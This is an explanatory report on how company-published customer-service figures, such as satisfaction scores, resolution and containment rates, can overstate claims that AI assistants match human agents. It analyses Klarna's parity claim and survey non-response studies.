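# How far company-reported outcome figures can be trusted when AI does customer-facing work

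## How customer service is measured and what a claim of AI-human parity says

Much customer service happens in contact centres, where staff answer calls, chats and emails, and managers track standard figures such as average call length and customer ratings. AI systems that converse in ordinary language now handle many of these contacts, alone or until a human takes over. Similar systems sell goods, collect debts and interview job applicants. The companies that run or sell these systems publish the standard figures as evidence that the AI does the work well. Some also make parity claims, meaning claims that AI does a job as well as human staff on some measure. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made a well-known parity claim about its AI assistant.

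What we can conclude from such a figure depends on which contacts it includes, which dropped out, and who did the counting. These details are easiest to see in a single case.

### One missing refund

Suppose a customer returns a coat and the shop promises a refund within five working days. On the eighth day the refund hasn't arrived, so she opens the chat window on the shop's website, and an AI answers.

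The chat software opens a record, usually called a session. According to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, a guide to the company's tool for building AI agents, a session begins as "unengaged" and becomes "engaged" once the customer's question triggers something more than a greeting. Only engaged sessions are included in Microsoft's resolution rate, the share of contacts that the company or its vendor counts as solved. One customer can produce two sessions by raising a new question after the closing message.

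Suppose an AI tells a customer that her refund is on its way and asks whether that settles the matter. It does not, but she is at work and lets the chat time out. Microsoft calls a session "resolved confirmed" if the user agrees that it succeeded and "resolved implied" if the user doesn't answer the closing question, and it counts both in the numerator of the resolution rate. Where the AI plans its own steps, a session that times out counts as an implied resolution as long as no step was waiting for the user's input. A customer who gives up after a complete but useless answer therefore looks the same in the log as one who got what she needed.

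No human took part, so the contact also counts toward the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human, whether or not the problem was solved. Vendors' wording can make it unclear that unsolved problems count too. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes its containment rate as the percentage of tasks "resolved without transferring to a human agent". Software can directly observe that no transfer took place, but it has to infer whether the problem was resolved.

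The shop then asks her to rate the chat from 1 to 5, and she ignores the request, as most people do. The customer satisfaction score (CSAT) is the average rating from those who answer. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers at the company T-Tech tested an AI support agent, customers rated 8.8% of its conversations. On Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, customers rated about 15% of the chats studied in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and 17% of those studied in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). If the customers who don't answer have different opinions from those who do, the average is wrong by an unknown amount, an error statisticians call non-response bias.

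When the customer writes again two days later because her money has still not arrived, her message counts as a repeat contact, the first sign in the data that her case was not resolved. Whether it is counted depends on the time window. In the T-Tech test, the repeat-contact rate for the AI group was 21.9% within 24 hours, 28.9% within 48 hours and 39.8% within five days, all for the same service. One Taobao experiment used a three-day window and the other a seven-day window, so their rates cannot be compared directly. A customer who telephones instead, or gives up, may never be counted.

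This time she asks for a person, which makes hers an escalated contact. Microsoft logs an escalation when the transfer step runs, whether or not a live agent picks up. In her case an agent does pick up, finds that the warehouse never scanned the coat, releases the refund, and spends a minute writing up the case. That minute counts towards average handling time. Genesys' *average handle time (AHT)*, from a large maker of contact-centre software, adds talk time, hold time and after-call work (plus dialling time for outgoing calls) and divides the total by the number of interactions handled. The time she spent queuing is not included. Microsoft's *agent business value metrics reference* uses the same name for the median time from the start of a session to its resolution.

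| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Who computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction score (CSAT) | Sum of the ratings, or number of favourable ratings | Number of ratings received | The company, through its survey software |
| Average handling time | Talk, hold and after-call time | Contacts handled | Contact-centre software |
| Containment rate | Contacts that end without reaching a human | Contacts the AI handled | The AI vendor's software |
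| Resolution rate | Contacts counted as solved | Contacts the AI handled; at Microsoft, engaged sessions only | The vendor's software, by the vendor's rule |
| Repeat-contact rate | Contacts followed by another about the same problem within the window | All contacts in the period | The company, which has to link the records |
| Escalation rate | Contacts passed from AI to a human | Contacts the AI handled; at Microsoft, engaged sessions only | The AI vendor's software |

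The customer's single refund problem thus produced one contained and resolved contact, one escalated contact and one repeat contact. She cares whether the money reached her account, which the payment system records, but none of the six measures uses that record.

Vendors know that a timeout is weak evidence of success, and some now use AI to judge success instead. AWS's *AI agent metrics* include a "goal success rate", for which a language model reads the record of each session and scores whether the AI met the customer's main objective accurately and in full. This is a more sensible test than a timeout, but the language model reads only the conversation, so it might well have passed the AI's answer in the first chat that the refund was on its way.

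### What a parity claim has to state

The claim "Our AI performs on a par with our human agents" can be checked only if the company names the measure, the two groups of customers and the period. The company also has to say how large a gap would still count as equal and how uncertain the observed gap is.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a company paper from October 2026, compared Javo, a sales chatbot, with the human sales staff on 20 websites that already had staffed live chat. It measured the share of visitors who sent at least one message and then bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead. The comparison ran from 1 May to 30 September 2026 and counted only visitors who first arrived during staffed hours. The rate was 11.26% for visitors assigned to the AI and 11.20% for those assigned to the staff. In relative terms the AI was 0.5% ahead, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly,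 the range of true differences that the data leave plausible) from 5.0% behind to 6.0% ahead.

The remaining element is the non-inferiority margin, Δ, which is the largest shortfall against humans that would still count as "as good". The researcher has to set it before seeing the data. The AI passes if the whole confidence interval for its difference from humans lies above −Δ. The idea comes from medicine, where a new treatment that is cheaper or gentler than the standard one may be worth having even if it is slightly less effective. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests that researchers choose Δ by asking how large an advantage for the standard they could accept given the new option's benefits. Tannenbaum reasons that because a conversation cost 6 cents with the AI and $3.40 with a human, a site owner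 might accept some loss of sales, but not more than a tenth.

The margin is 10% in the paper's analysis plan and 7% in its results, with no explanation. The AI passes either way, because the worst plausible shortfall is 5%, and the change made the test stricter. Still, a margin is meant to stop the researcher from choosing the standard after seeing the results, and it can't do that if it changes. Tannenbaum, who founded the company that sells Javo, states that the study was not registered and had no independent statistical review. Tannenbaum also acknowledges that the people who chose to write to the AI may have differed from those who chose to write to the staff, since the AI introduced itself as an AI and the staff appeared under their first names.

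It also matters who bears the shortfall. A shop owner who accepts a few lost sales in exchange for cheaper chats is risking his own money. In the refund case, customers bear it. A margin of three percentage points on the resolution rate would mean that, in a million contacts a year, up to 30,000 more customers could go without a solution while the AI still counted as equal to the staff. Axelsson adds that non-inferiority means something only if the standard is good, so matching understaffed, badly trained agents does little to recommend an AI.

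### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Companies often claim equality on the weaker evidence that they looked for a difference and found none that was statistically significant. A significance test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two groups were the same. Researchers conventionally call the gap significant when this probability, the p-value, is below 5%.

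Suppose a shop checks 50 refund chats handled by AI and 50 handled by humans, and finds that the AI solved 35 (70%) and the humans 40 (80%). That gap is large enough to matter to a manager, but the p-value is about 0.25, so the shop could truthfully announce "no significant difference". The 95% confidence interval gives a fairer picture, because it shows that the AI could be anywhere from 27 points worse than the staff to 7 points better. With 1,000 chats on each side and the same percentages, the interval would run from 14 points worse to 6 points worse, which would rule out parity. The AI performs equally well in both cases, but the smaller sample gives less information about it.

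To support a claim of parity, the shop needs a narrow confidence interval for the difference between the AI and the humans, and the whole interval must fall within a margin fixed in advance. If 5,000 chats on each side gave 79.5% for the AI and 80% for the humans, the interval would run from about 2 points worse for the AI to 1 point better, which is within a three-point margin.

A non-significant difference does not show that two groups are equivalent. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, illustrate this with the heart rates of two small groups of people, which differ with a p-value of 0.28. The data cannot rule out a gap of more than three beats per minute, so they support neither a difference nor equivalence, and it would be careless to write that heart rate did not differ. Medical researchers have long made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*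 summarises a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them the conclusion rested on a non-significant test of superiority, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set beforehand.

In the T-Tech experiment, customers gave the new AI agent an average rating of 4.38 and the older scripted bot 4.45. Negative ratings were slightly more common for the AI, at 20.4% against 18.8%. Stoianov and colleagues report that neither difference was statistically significant. They do not claim that the two were equal, and they would have had no basis for doing so, since they did not set a margin within which satisfaction would count as equal and give no confidence interval for it.

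### What random assignment adds

Even a large sample with a narrow interval can mislead if the AI and the staff served different kinds of customers. The shop might send simple refund questions to the AI and disputed ones to staff, or impatient customers might insist on a human. This is called selection, and it can make the AI look better or worse than it is.

A randomised experiment removes this problem. Software randomly assigns each customer who writes in to either the AI or a human. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how hard the problem is or how angry the customer feels, with enough customers the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Axelsson explains that if the groups then fare differently, the difference must come from the service they got, unless it comes from chance imbalances or systematic loss of data. A company that already uses AI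 for most contacts can get the same benefit by continuing to send a randomly chosen group of contacts, called a holdout, to humans.

The company must also analyse customers in the group they were randomly assigned to. A chat that the AI fails to handle and passes to a human still counts as the AI's, because otherwise its failures would drop out of its results. Axelsson points out that in a non-inferiority trial, sloppy delivery of the treatment pushes the result towards "no difference". Under this rule, an AI that handed most of its chats to staff within a minute would get results much like the staff's, so a parity claim should be reported with the escalation rate.

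Random assignment does not prevent response bias in a customer survey, because customers decide whether to answer after they are assigned. In the T-Tech test, customers rated 10.1% of conversations with the old bot and 8.8% of those with the new agent, so the two average ratings may come from different kinds of customers even though the full groups were alike.

An experiment can show only how the groups it compares differ. T-Tech compared an AI with an older bot. Ni and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 service workers an AI assistant, which tests whether AI helps humans. Both designs are sound, but neither could show that AI does the job as well as a human.

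### Who relies on the figures

Managers use these figures to decide how many people to employ, and vendors help them by converting chats into hours of work saved. Microsoft estimates the hours an agent saves partly by counting how often it refers to a source in its knowledge base and multiplying by a default of six minutes per reference. It values each hour at $72 unless the customer enters another rate. On those defaults, 100,000 references in a month become 10,000 hours, which is worth $720,000 and equals the work of about 62 full-time staff at 160 hours a month each. The six minutes come from Microsoft's own research and the $72 from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on what employers pay for labour, so a firm can get these estimates without timing any of its own workers.

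Investors read such numbers as signs of future profit. Businesses that buy AI agents compare vendors by resolution rate, and some pay per resolution, so the rule for counting resolutions affects what they pay. Governments face the same choice when they put AI on public telephone lines or write rules for the service that companies must provide. All of them usually have to trust the company that publishes the figures, because it owns the chat logs, survey answers, routing rules and records of which customers came back. An outsider who doubts a satisfaction score of 4.4 can seldom find out how many customers answered, let alone recalculate the score.

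The following cases test whether these published figures still support the claims based on them once we take into account the customers who stay silent, the counting rules, and how enquiries are sorted between AI and staff. They also show what changes when someone outside the company, such as a researcher, regulator or auditor, gets access to the underlying records.

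## Klarna's claim that its AI assistant matched human agents

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, and its customers write in about refunds, returns, cancelled orders and invoices they think are wrong. On 27 February 2024, a month after an assistant built on OpenAI's technology went live worldwide, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and was "on par with human agents" on customer satisfaction score. It also reported that customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, which it credited to more accurate answers. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

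The assistant also worked around the clock, in 23 markets and more than 35 languages, and customers could still ask for a live agent. OpenAI's customer page, *Klarna*, repeats the same results. Neither company explained how Klarna arrived at them.

Klarna claimed parity with human agents only on customer satisfaction. It said the assistant did better than what came before on speed and repeat inquiries, but it gave no time window for counting a repeat. With one month of data, the window must have been short for many chats, since a customer who wrote in the last week had at most a week to come back. Klarna also gave no starting rate, so the 25% drop in repeat inquiries could have been from 40% to 30% or from 8% to 6%. The drop could reflect better answers, but also easier questions or customers who gave up.

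### Checking the 700 agents

The figure of 700 is a full-time equivalent, meaning the number of full-time staff the workload would take. If 700 people had handled 2.3 million chats in a month, each would have handled about 3,290. At 11 minutes per chat, that is about 600 hours each, compared with roughly 160 hours in a full-time working month.

The announcement therefore can't mean that a human agent spends 11 minutes on one customer and then turns to the next. At that pace, the assistant would have been doing the work of more than 2,600 people, far more than Klarna claimed. The table shows how the number of agents changes with the assumption about their time.

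| Assumption about a human agent's time | Agents needed for 2.3 million chats a month |
|---|---|
| 11 minutes per chat, one chat at a time | about 2,640 |
| 11 minutes per chat, four chats at once | about 660 |
| 3 minutes of actual work per chat | about 720 |
| 2 minutes of actual work per chat | about 480 |

Two of these assumptions give a figure close to 700, and both are reasonable. Chat agents often handle several conversations at once, because customers take time to type or look up an order number. Klarna's figures would require each agent to have nearly four chats open throughout the working day, with no breaks or quiet hours. That is a heavy load, but perhaps possible for simple questions.

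Alternatively, the 11 minutes may be the total time from the customer's first message to the resolution, including the queue and any pauses. The agent could easily have spent only 3 of those minutes on the question. Later descriptions slightly favor this reading. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) gives the 11 and 2 minutes as average resolution times. In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive (2025) that response times had improved by 82%, which matches a fall from 11 minutes to 2. If the figure measures response time, much of the gain may come from removing the queue. Customers benefit from that, but it isn't evidence that the assistant handles a question better than a person does.

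Klarna did not say which reading was right. Its co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave a different explanation in an interview, CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024). Klarna buys its customer service from outside suppliers and employs no agents itself. He said it had needed about 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. On this account, the 700 is a drop in the number of agents Klarna paid for, not an estimate from chat times. That would make it a better figure than the arithmetic suggests, because the agents who finish the chats that the assistant can't handle would still be counted. But the drop would also reflect anything else that changed in the same months. For instance, Klarna had already given its human agents an AI helper, which may also have reduced the need for staff.

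The interview also allows a comparison of the assistant's workload with that of the human agents. The assistant took two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents. If it handled 2.3 million chats, the humans handled about 1.15 million. Spread over some 2,300 remaining agents, that is 500 chats each a month, or 19 minutes of working time per chat, while the chats that went to the assistant would have taken a human about 3 minutes each. This estimate is rough because the remaining agents may also have answered telephones and emails, and customers may have asked the assistant questions they would not have queued to ask a human. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole sixfold gap, and the likeliest reason for part of it is that the assistant got the short, simple chats.

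### What "on par" leaves open

Klarna published neither of the satisfaction scores it was comparing, so a reader can't tell whether "on par" meant, say, 4.41 against 4.40 or 4.2 against 4.4.

Klarna also didn't publish a margin of error, though this is probably the least serious omission. If one customer in ten rated the chat, in line with response rates at T-Tech and Taobao, Klarna would have had about 230,000 ratings for the assistant and 115,000 for the staff. With a typical spread of ratings on a five-point scale, that would be enough to estimate the difference to within about a hundredth of a point. Chance is therefore a minor concern, and the missing non-inferiority margin is a more serious one.

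The missing response rate is also a serious problem, because a large sample does not remove non-response bias. Frustrated customers may have been more likely to leave without responding after dealing with the assistant than after dealing with a person, which would make the assistant look better. The opposite is also possible. Readers would need a separate response rate for each group to judge.

Klarna didn't publish the survey's wording either. Customers asked to rate "this chat" may reward a quick, polite answer, and customers asked whether their problem is solved may not know until the refund arrives. It is also unclear whether the score was an average or the share of favourable ratings, and whether customers who used the assistant and those who dealt with staff got the same question at the same point.

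The case mix, meaning the proportions of easy and hard problems, may also have differed between the two groups. Klarna's customers could choose a live agent, and Siemiatkowski told CBS that people who "choose to interact with the AI chatbot" were very happy with it. People who choose a service tend to be those it suits. If they also brought simpler problems, as the staffing figures suggest, the assistant could have matched the human agents' average even if those agents would have done better on the same chats.

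The last omission is how Klarna counted chats that the assistant passed to human agents. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) recounts that Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the assistant in 2024 and found it "underwhelming". It recited Klarna's documentation accurately and then quickly passed him on, so it worked as a filter in front of human support. Orosz also praised it for not inventing answers. One person's test can't show how often the assistant handed customers over like this, but it shows why the counting rule matters. If Klarna counted such chats among the 2.3 million, the assistant did less of the work than the total implies. If it credited their ratings to the staff, the human agents' score included customers who were already annoyed. If it left them out of both scores, neither score reflected the assistant's failures.

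Klarna probably had better evidence than the satisfaction score. Siemiatkowski told CBS that the key metric was whether the assistant made fewer mistakes than humans on average, and that the company made sure the assistant's mistakes were also less severe. This is a stronger claim than parity and relates more directly to whether customers got the right answer, but he gave no error rates for the assistant or for human agents.

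### The savings in the prospectus

In its March 2025 prospectus for a planned share sale in New York, Klarna reported that the assistant did the work of more than 800 full-time staff and "delivered $39 million of cost savings in 2024". The reported savings were close to the $40 million forecast and equal to about 1.3% of Klarna's total expenses of $2.9 billion for the year. The Information called the company's AI savings "measly".

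A saving is the difference between what a company spent and an estimate of what it would have spent otherwise. Siemiatkowski had told CBS that the $40 million was the gap between Klarna's budget for outside suppliers and what it now expected to pay them, so a more generous budget would have produced a larger saving.

Klarna's accounts offer a partial check. Fintech Takes (2025), a newsletter on financial technology, used the prospectus to show that Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The assistant launched in early 2024, so spending fell by more in the year before it ($47 million) than in its first year ($37 million). If spending had fallen by the same percentage in 2024 as in 2023, it would have reached $201 million without the assistant. The assistant may still have saved money, because the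 first cuts may have been the easiest, and the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 27% over the two years, which should have brought more questions. But the fall in spending can't confirm the claimed $39 million saving, and it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

### "Lower quality"

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human if they wanted one. Ivanova's article in Fortune, like much of the press coverage, presented this as a reversal after years of boasting about AI.

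The change was smaller than the headlines implied. Ivanova reports that Klarna had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot, which Siemiatkowski likened to Uber because the agents would choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A spokesperson told Fortune that "we're very much still AI-first". According to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* (2025), the new recruits would replace the few thousand human agents Klarna was paying through suppliers. If so, Klarna was mainly replacing some human agents with others while continuing to use the assistant.

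*Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (Floyd March, 2025) reports that the chief executive, Siemiatkowski, clarified his position on a podcast later that month. He argued that customer service had historically relied on outsourced agents who had limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates, and that Klarna now wanted skilled people who understood its product. The complaint about "lower quality" may therefore have been partly about the cheap human support. If so, the assistant had matched a weak standard in 2024, and parity meant less than it sounded. Siemiatkowski also conceded that Klarna had not been especially good at telephone menus and help pages, so some of the questions the assistant handled might never have reached an agent at a better-organised company.

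Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, took the remark as a judgment on the AI. She told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs, and that customers complained of generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. She offered no figures, and she suspected that the approaching share sale had influenced how Klarna presented its savings.

Neither interpretation proves that the 2024 score was false. It covered one month of ratings, and the average could have been accurate even if a minority of customers with difficult problems got poor service. In his clarification, Siemiatkowski said that AI was often more efficient than people on basic tasks, such as checking whether a payment had gone through, but that customers with complex problems tended to be more satisfied with a skilled agent. If that was also true in February 2024, the single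 average hid the cases in which the assistant was worse, and "on par" did not show that it did the staff's job as well as they did. A score for each type of problem would have been much more informative, and Klarna had evidently looked at the results that way by May 2025.

That same month Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had held steady. CX Dive (2025) reported from Klarna's first-quarter results that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down from $0.32 two years earlier, and that satisfaction had not suffered after the assistant's launch. Finextra's *Klarna reports fourth profitable quarter before one-time costs take a bite* (2025) quotes Klarna as saying it had cut costs "whilst maintaining customer satisfaction levels". This claim compares customer satisfaction over time, whereas the 2024 claim compared the assistant with human agents. The cost comparison also starts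 in early 2023, about a year before the assistant existed. Because the figure is a cost per purchase, it falls whenever people buy more without asking more questions.

### 853 agents and $60 million

In November 2025, on Klarna's first earnings call since listing its shares that September, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant used to do about 700 full-time jobs and now did about 853, saving $60 million, according to Klarna's *KLAR Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The 700 figure dates from February 2024, not from the beginning of 2025 as CX Dive reports, and Klarna's March 2025 prospectus had already put the number above 800. Most of the growth had therefore happened by then, and the assistant added only about 50 jobs' worth of work in the following eight months.

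Siemiatkowski did not say what period the $60 million covered. The prospectus figures work out to about $49,000 a year for each agent replaced, and at that rate 853 agents would save about $42 million a year. The $60 million could be the total saved over roughly a year and a half, which is close to the time since launch. If it is an annual saving, either the cost of each agent replaced had risen by over 40% or Klarna had changed how it calculated the saving.

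Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $44 million a year earlier, according to its *Q3 25 Earnings Press Release* (2025). CX Dive gives $50 million and $42 million. Revenue grew faster, by 26%, so these costs fell slightly as a share of revenue. They might well have been higher without the assistant, but outsiders again have only Klarna's estimate of how much higher.

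Klarna repeated the parity claim in its presentation for the same quarter, calling satisfaction with the assistant "on-par" with a human agent, according to CX Dive. The claim had the same form as in the assistant's first month, although by then the assistant had been running for almost two years, the company had publicly worried about quality, and its chief executive had explained that the comparison with human agents depended on the type of problem. Siemiatkowski also told investors on the call that Klarna interviews more than 200 consumers and inspects 5,000 interactions in detail every week. He didn't say how many of those were service chats, but a comparison of AI and human answers drawn from reviews like these would have been more useful to investors than the word "on-par".

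In its February 2026 report on the last quarter of 2025, Klarna (2026) described its AI productivity in terms of revenue per employee, which had reached $1.24 million. That figure has almost no bearing on customer service, because the agents whose work the assistant took over were never Klarna's employees. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a new "AI-assistant" that works through WhatsApp and iMessage. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a first group of users has access so far. The new assistant helps people shop, make bookings and return goods, so the 2024 satisfaction score is for a different product with nearly the same name.

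## Samsung's chat ratings and the customers who do not answer surveys

Klarna's parity claim relied on customers who chose to rate their chats, and Klarna never published how many did. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) also covers customers who gave no rating. The researchers analysed a year of conversations from the live chat on Samsung's US support site, keeping those about mobile phones and dropping the shortest, which left 166,843. The agents were human, so the study can't show how well AI serves customers. But Samsung used the same sort of survey that companies now use for AI, letting customers rate each chat from one to five stars when it ended.

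Only 16.2% of customers gave a rating, and Park and colleagues suspected that many of the others had been unhappy and had left without giving one. The published score would still have looked good, with an average of 3.79, 45% of ratings at five stars, and 79.7% at three stars or more.

### Estimating the missing ratings

To test this, they trained a neural network on the 27,057 rated chats. The network processed the words of each chat in order, along with markers for short, medium and long pauses, and predicted whether the customer would give one or two stars (which they called dissatisfied) or three or more. They held back a fifth of the chats for testing. The best version was right 81% of the time and identified 82.5% of the dissatisfied customers.

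They then ran the network on the chats without ratings. It classed 54.5% of those customers as dissatisfied, compared with 20.3% of those who had answered the survey. If that is right, only 45.5% of the customers who didn't answer would have given three stars or more, and the share for all customers would be about 51%, not the 79.7% among those who answered.

The network makes many mistakes, so part of this gap could come from its errors. The test results imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the customers who were not dissatisfied. If the silent customers had been as happy as the ones who answered, it would have flagged about 33% of them, well below 54.5%. For errors alone to explain the gap, it would have had to wrongly flag nearly half of the silent customers who were not dissatisfied, more than twice the rate in the test.

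That could have happened to some extent, because the network learned only from chats whose customers answered the survey. *Mining the Minds of Customers from Online Chat Logs* (2015), an earlier study of online service chats, found that agents tended to ask for a rating when a conversation seemed to have gone well, and that the word "survey" appeared much more often in satisfied chats. A network trained on such data may learn that a chat without the usual polite ending went badly, and so misjudge customers who got their answer and closed the window.

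Park and colleagues also had three people read 100 of the unrated chats and judge whether each customer was dissatisfied. The majority verdict agreed only weakly with the network's, with a kappa of 0.296 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the readers' majority and the network each classed about half the customers as dissatisfied, they agreed on about 65 of the 100 chats. The three readers did not agree very closely with one another either (kappa 0.508), so they may not be a good standard. Park and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 customers the readers judged dissatisfied, which would have been a useful second estimate.

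Customers who did not answer the survey were probably less happy than those who did, but the 54.5% figure is rough because it comes from one company and one product, and nobody asked the silent customers directly.

In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) tried the same idea with a modern language model, GPT-4.1. They work for Dimension Labs and used its software to study 8,880 chats and calls to a consumer-goods company. Customers had rated about 6% of these contacts. The model read each transcript and predicted the customer's overall satisfaction on a five-point scale. Its predictions averaged 3.62 for contacts with a rating and 2.91 for those without.

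This supports the Samsung result, but the size of the gap is again uncertain. Hong and Potteiger could check the predictions only against customers who had left ratings, where the correlation was 0.65. Most ratings came from chat, whereas the unrated contacts included telephone calls, so some of the gap may be a difference between chats and calls.

They also read the 83 chats in which the prediction missed the customer's rating by two points or more. In 23 of them, the model had given a high score to a polite, fluent conversation in which the customer never got what they wanted. This mistake is worrying in a tool that might judge AI agents, since they are especially good at sounding fluent. In another 29, the customer gave a high rating although the problem was still unsolved. One customer who was waiting for a free sample got a case number and a promise of a reply within two working days,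 and gave five stars when the model had predicted two.

Customers who don't answer surveys may be happier than those who do. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 461,689 sessions with a telecoms company's chatbot from 2016 and 2017. Customers rated 7.5% of the sessions, giving an average of 2.16 out of 5. A statistical model that jointly estimated who left a rating and what rating they left suggested that customers who were unusually inclined to rate also tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.49), so the silent customers may have been happier than the score implied. This estimate assumes that the type of request affects whether customers rate the chat but not how they rate it. That is doubtful, because someone who wants a link and someone with a complaint probably differ in both. Still, a company can't assume that its score is too high, or that the error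 goes in the same direction for its AI and its staff.

### How large the error can be

The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

error in the published score = non-response rate × (score of those who answered − score of those who did not)

At Samsung, using the network's estimate, this is 0.838 × (79.7 − 45.5), or about 29 percentage points. Under this formula, a low response rate alone doesn't bias the score. If the silent customers are just as satisfied as the others, the second factor is zero and the score is right even if only 1% answer. But the company doesn't know the second factor, because it has no ratings from the silent customers.

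Without an estimate of that factor, the company can still calculate the best and worst cases. If every Samsung customer who did not answer the survey would have given three stars or more, the true share would be 96.7%. If none of them would have, it would be 12.9%. The 83.8-point gap equals the non-response rate. Park and colleagues mention that only 1–3% of chat customers in countries such as India, Canada and the United Kingdom answered the survey, so the two cases there would be at least 97 points apart.

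Neither the best case nor the worst case is realistic, but the company can narrow the range between them only by making an assumption about the customers who didn't respond or getting some information about them. Collecting more ratings at the same response rate doesn't help, because ten times as many Samsung chats would give the same best and worst cases.

### A false gap between AI and staff

A parity claim compares two scores, and the errors in them would cancel out if customers answered surveys the same way after dealing with AI as after dealing with a person. Suppose instead that the AI and the staff each serve 1,000 customers and satisfy 70% of them. In both groups, 20% of satisfied customers answer the survey. Among dissatisfied customers, 20% of those served by staff answer, but only 10% of those served by the AI do, perhaps because they see no point in complaining to a machine.

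| | AI | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 700 | 700 |
| Ratings from satisfied customers | 140 | 140 |
| Dissatisfied customers | 300 | 300 |
| Ratings from dissatisfied customers | 30 | 60 |
| Response rate | 17% | 20% |
| Published satisfaction score | 82% | 70% |

The AI appears to be 12 points better although the two are equally good. With the same response habits, an AI that satisfied only 54% of its customers would score 70% and look "on par" with staff who satisfied 70%. Similar response rates, such as the 17% and 20% here, therefore don't show that the two scores are comparable.

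The example assumes that everyone gets the survey and nobody tries to influence the answers. In practice, a company may never offer the survey to some callers, and staff whose pay depends on ratings may press customers for good ones. The response rates in the example are invented, and the AI would look worse than it is if dissatisfied customers were the ones more likely to answer. If 20% of the dissatisfied customers served by the AI answered and 10% of the satisfied ones did, the AI would score 54%.

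### Whether equal ratings mean equal service

Even if every customer answered, a rating would measure more than the quality of the service, because customers also react to who or what served them. *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots* (Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues, 2023) compared bots and humans in real interactions in the laboratory and in the field. Customers rated the service lower when a bot provided it, even when the service was identical. The researchers attribute this to customers seeing automation as something a company does for its own benefit, to cut costs. According to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023), people who thought they were dealing with a bot gave lower ratings whether or not they were right.

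On this evidence, an AI that gets the same rating as the staff may have served its customers better. But in one of the experiments, a bot that answered every question far faster than the human got the higher rating. Klarna's assistant was also much faster than the service it replaced, so speed may have made up for some customers' dislike of bots. If so, the AI could have matched the staff's average rating with answers that were faster but worse.

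Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results from 327 experiments, published up to June 2023, that compared robots, chatbots or algorithms with people. They expressed each result as a correlation, which is negative if customers responded less well to the machine. The average was −0.24 for opinions about chatbots themselves. For all three kinds of machine together, it was −0.19 for opinions about the agent and −0.07 for opinions about the company. For customers' behaviour, such as buying or choosing, it was between −0.04 and −0.01. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers buy from machines as readily as from people.

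That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The behavioural averages do not differ significantly from zero, but their p-values imply margins of error of roughly 0.1 to 0.18, so the true effect on behaviour could be about as large as the overall penalty of −0.13. The contrast between behaviour and opinions still matters, because a satisfaction score is an opinion, usually about the agent. A company that compares its AI with its staff on satisfaction is using one of the measures on which machines tend to do worst. Gelbrich and colleagues also found that the penalty was smaller when the customer got bad news. People may take a refusal less personally when it comes from a machine, so an AI that mostly handles rejected refunds might score closer to the staff than one that mostly handles approved ones.

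#### Anger and small talk

A customer's mood beforehand also affects the rating. Crolic and colleagues asked 201 people to imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Some read a version with delays, long waits and transfers between agents, which was meant to make them angry. All the participants then dealt with either a plain "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", a chatbot with a face that wrote in the first person. The angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars on average and the plain bot 2.58. The others rated Jamie slightly higher, at 3.44 against 3.16, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers found that a humanlike bot raises expectations and that angry customers rate it lower when it falls short. In a further experiment, this penalty disappeared when the bot solved the problem.

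The bots followed essentially the same script, so the half-star gap among the angry participants came from how the bot was presented. If a company sends billing disputes to one channel and product questions to another, the anger customers already feel will also affect the comparison between the two channels.

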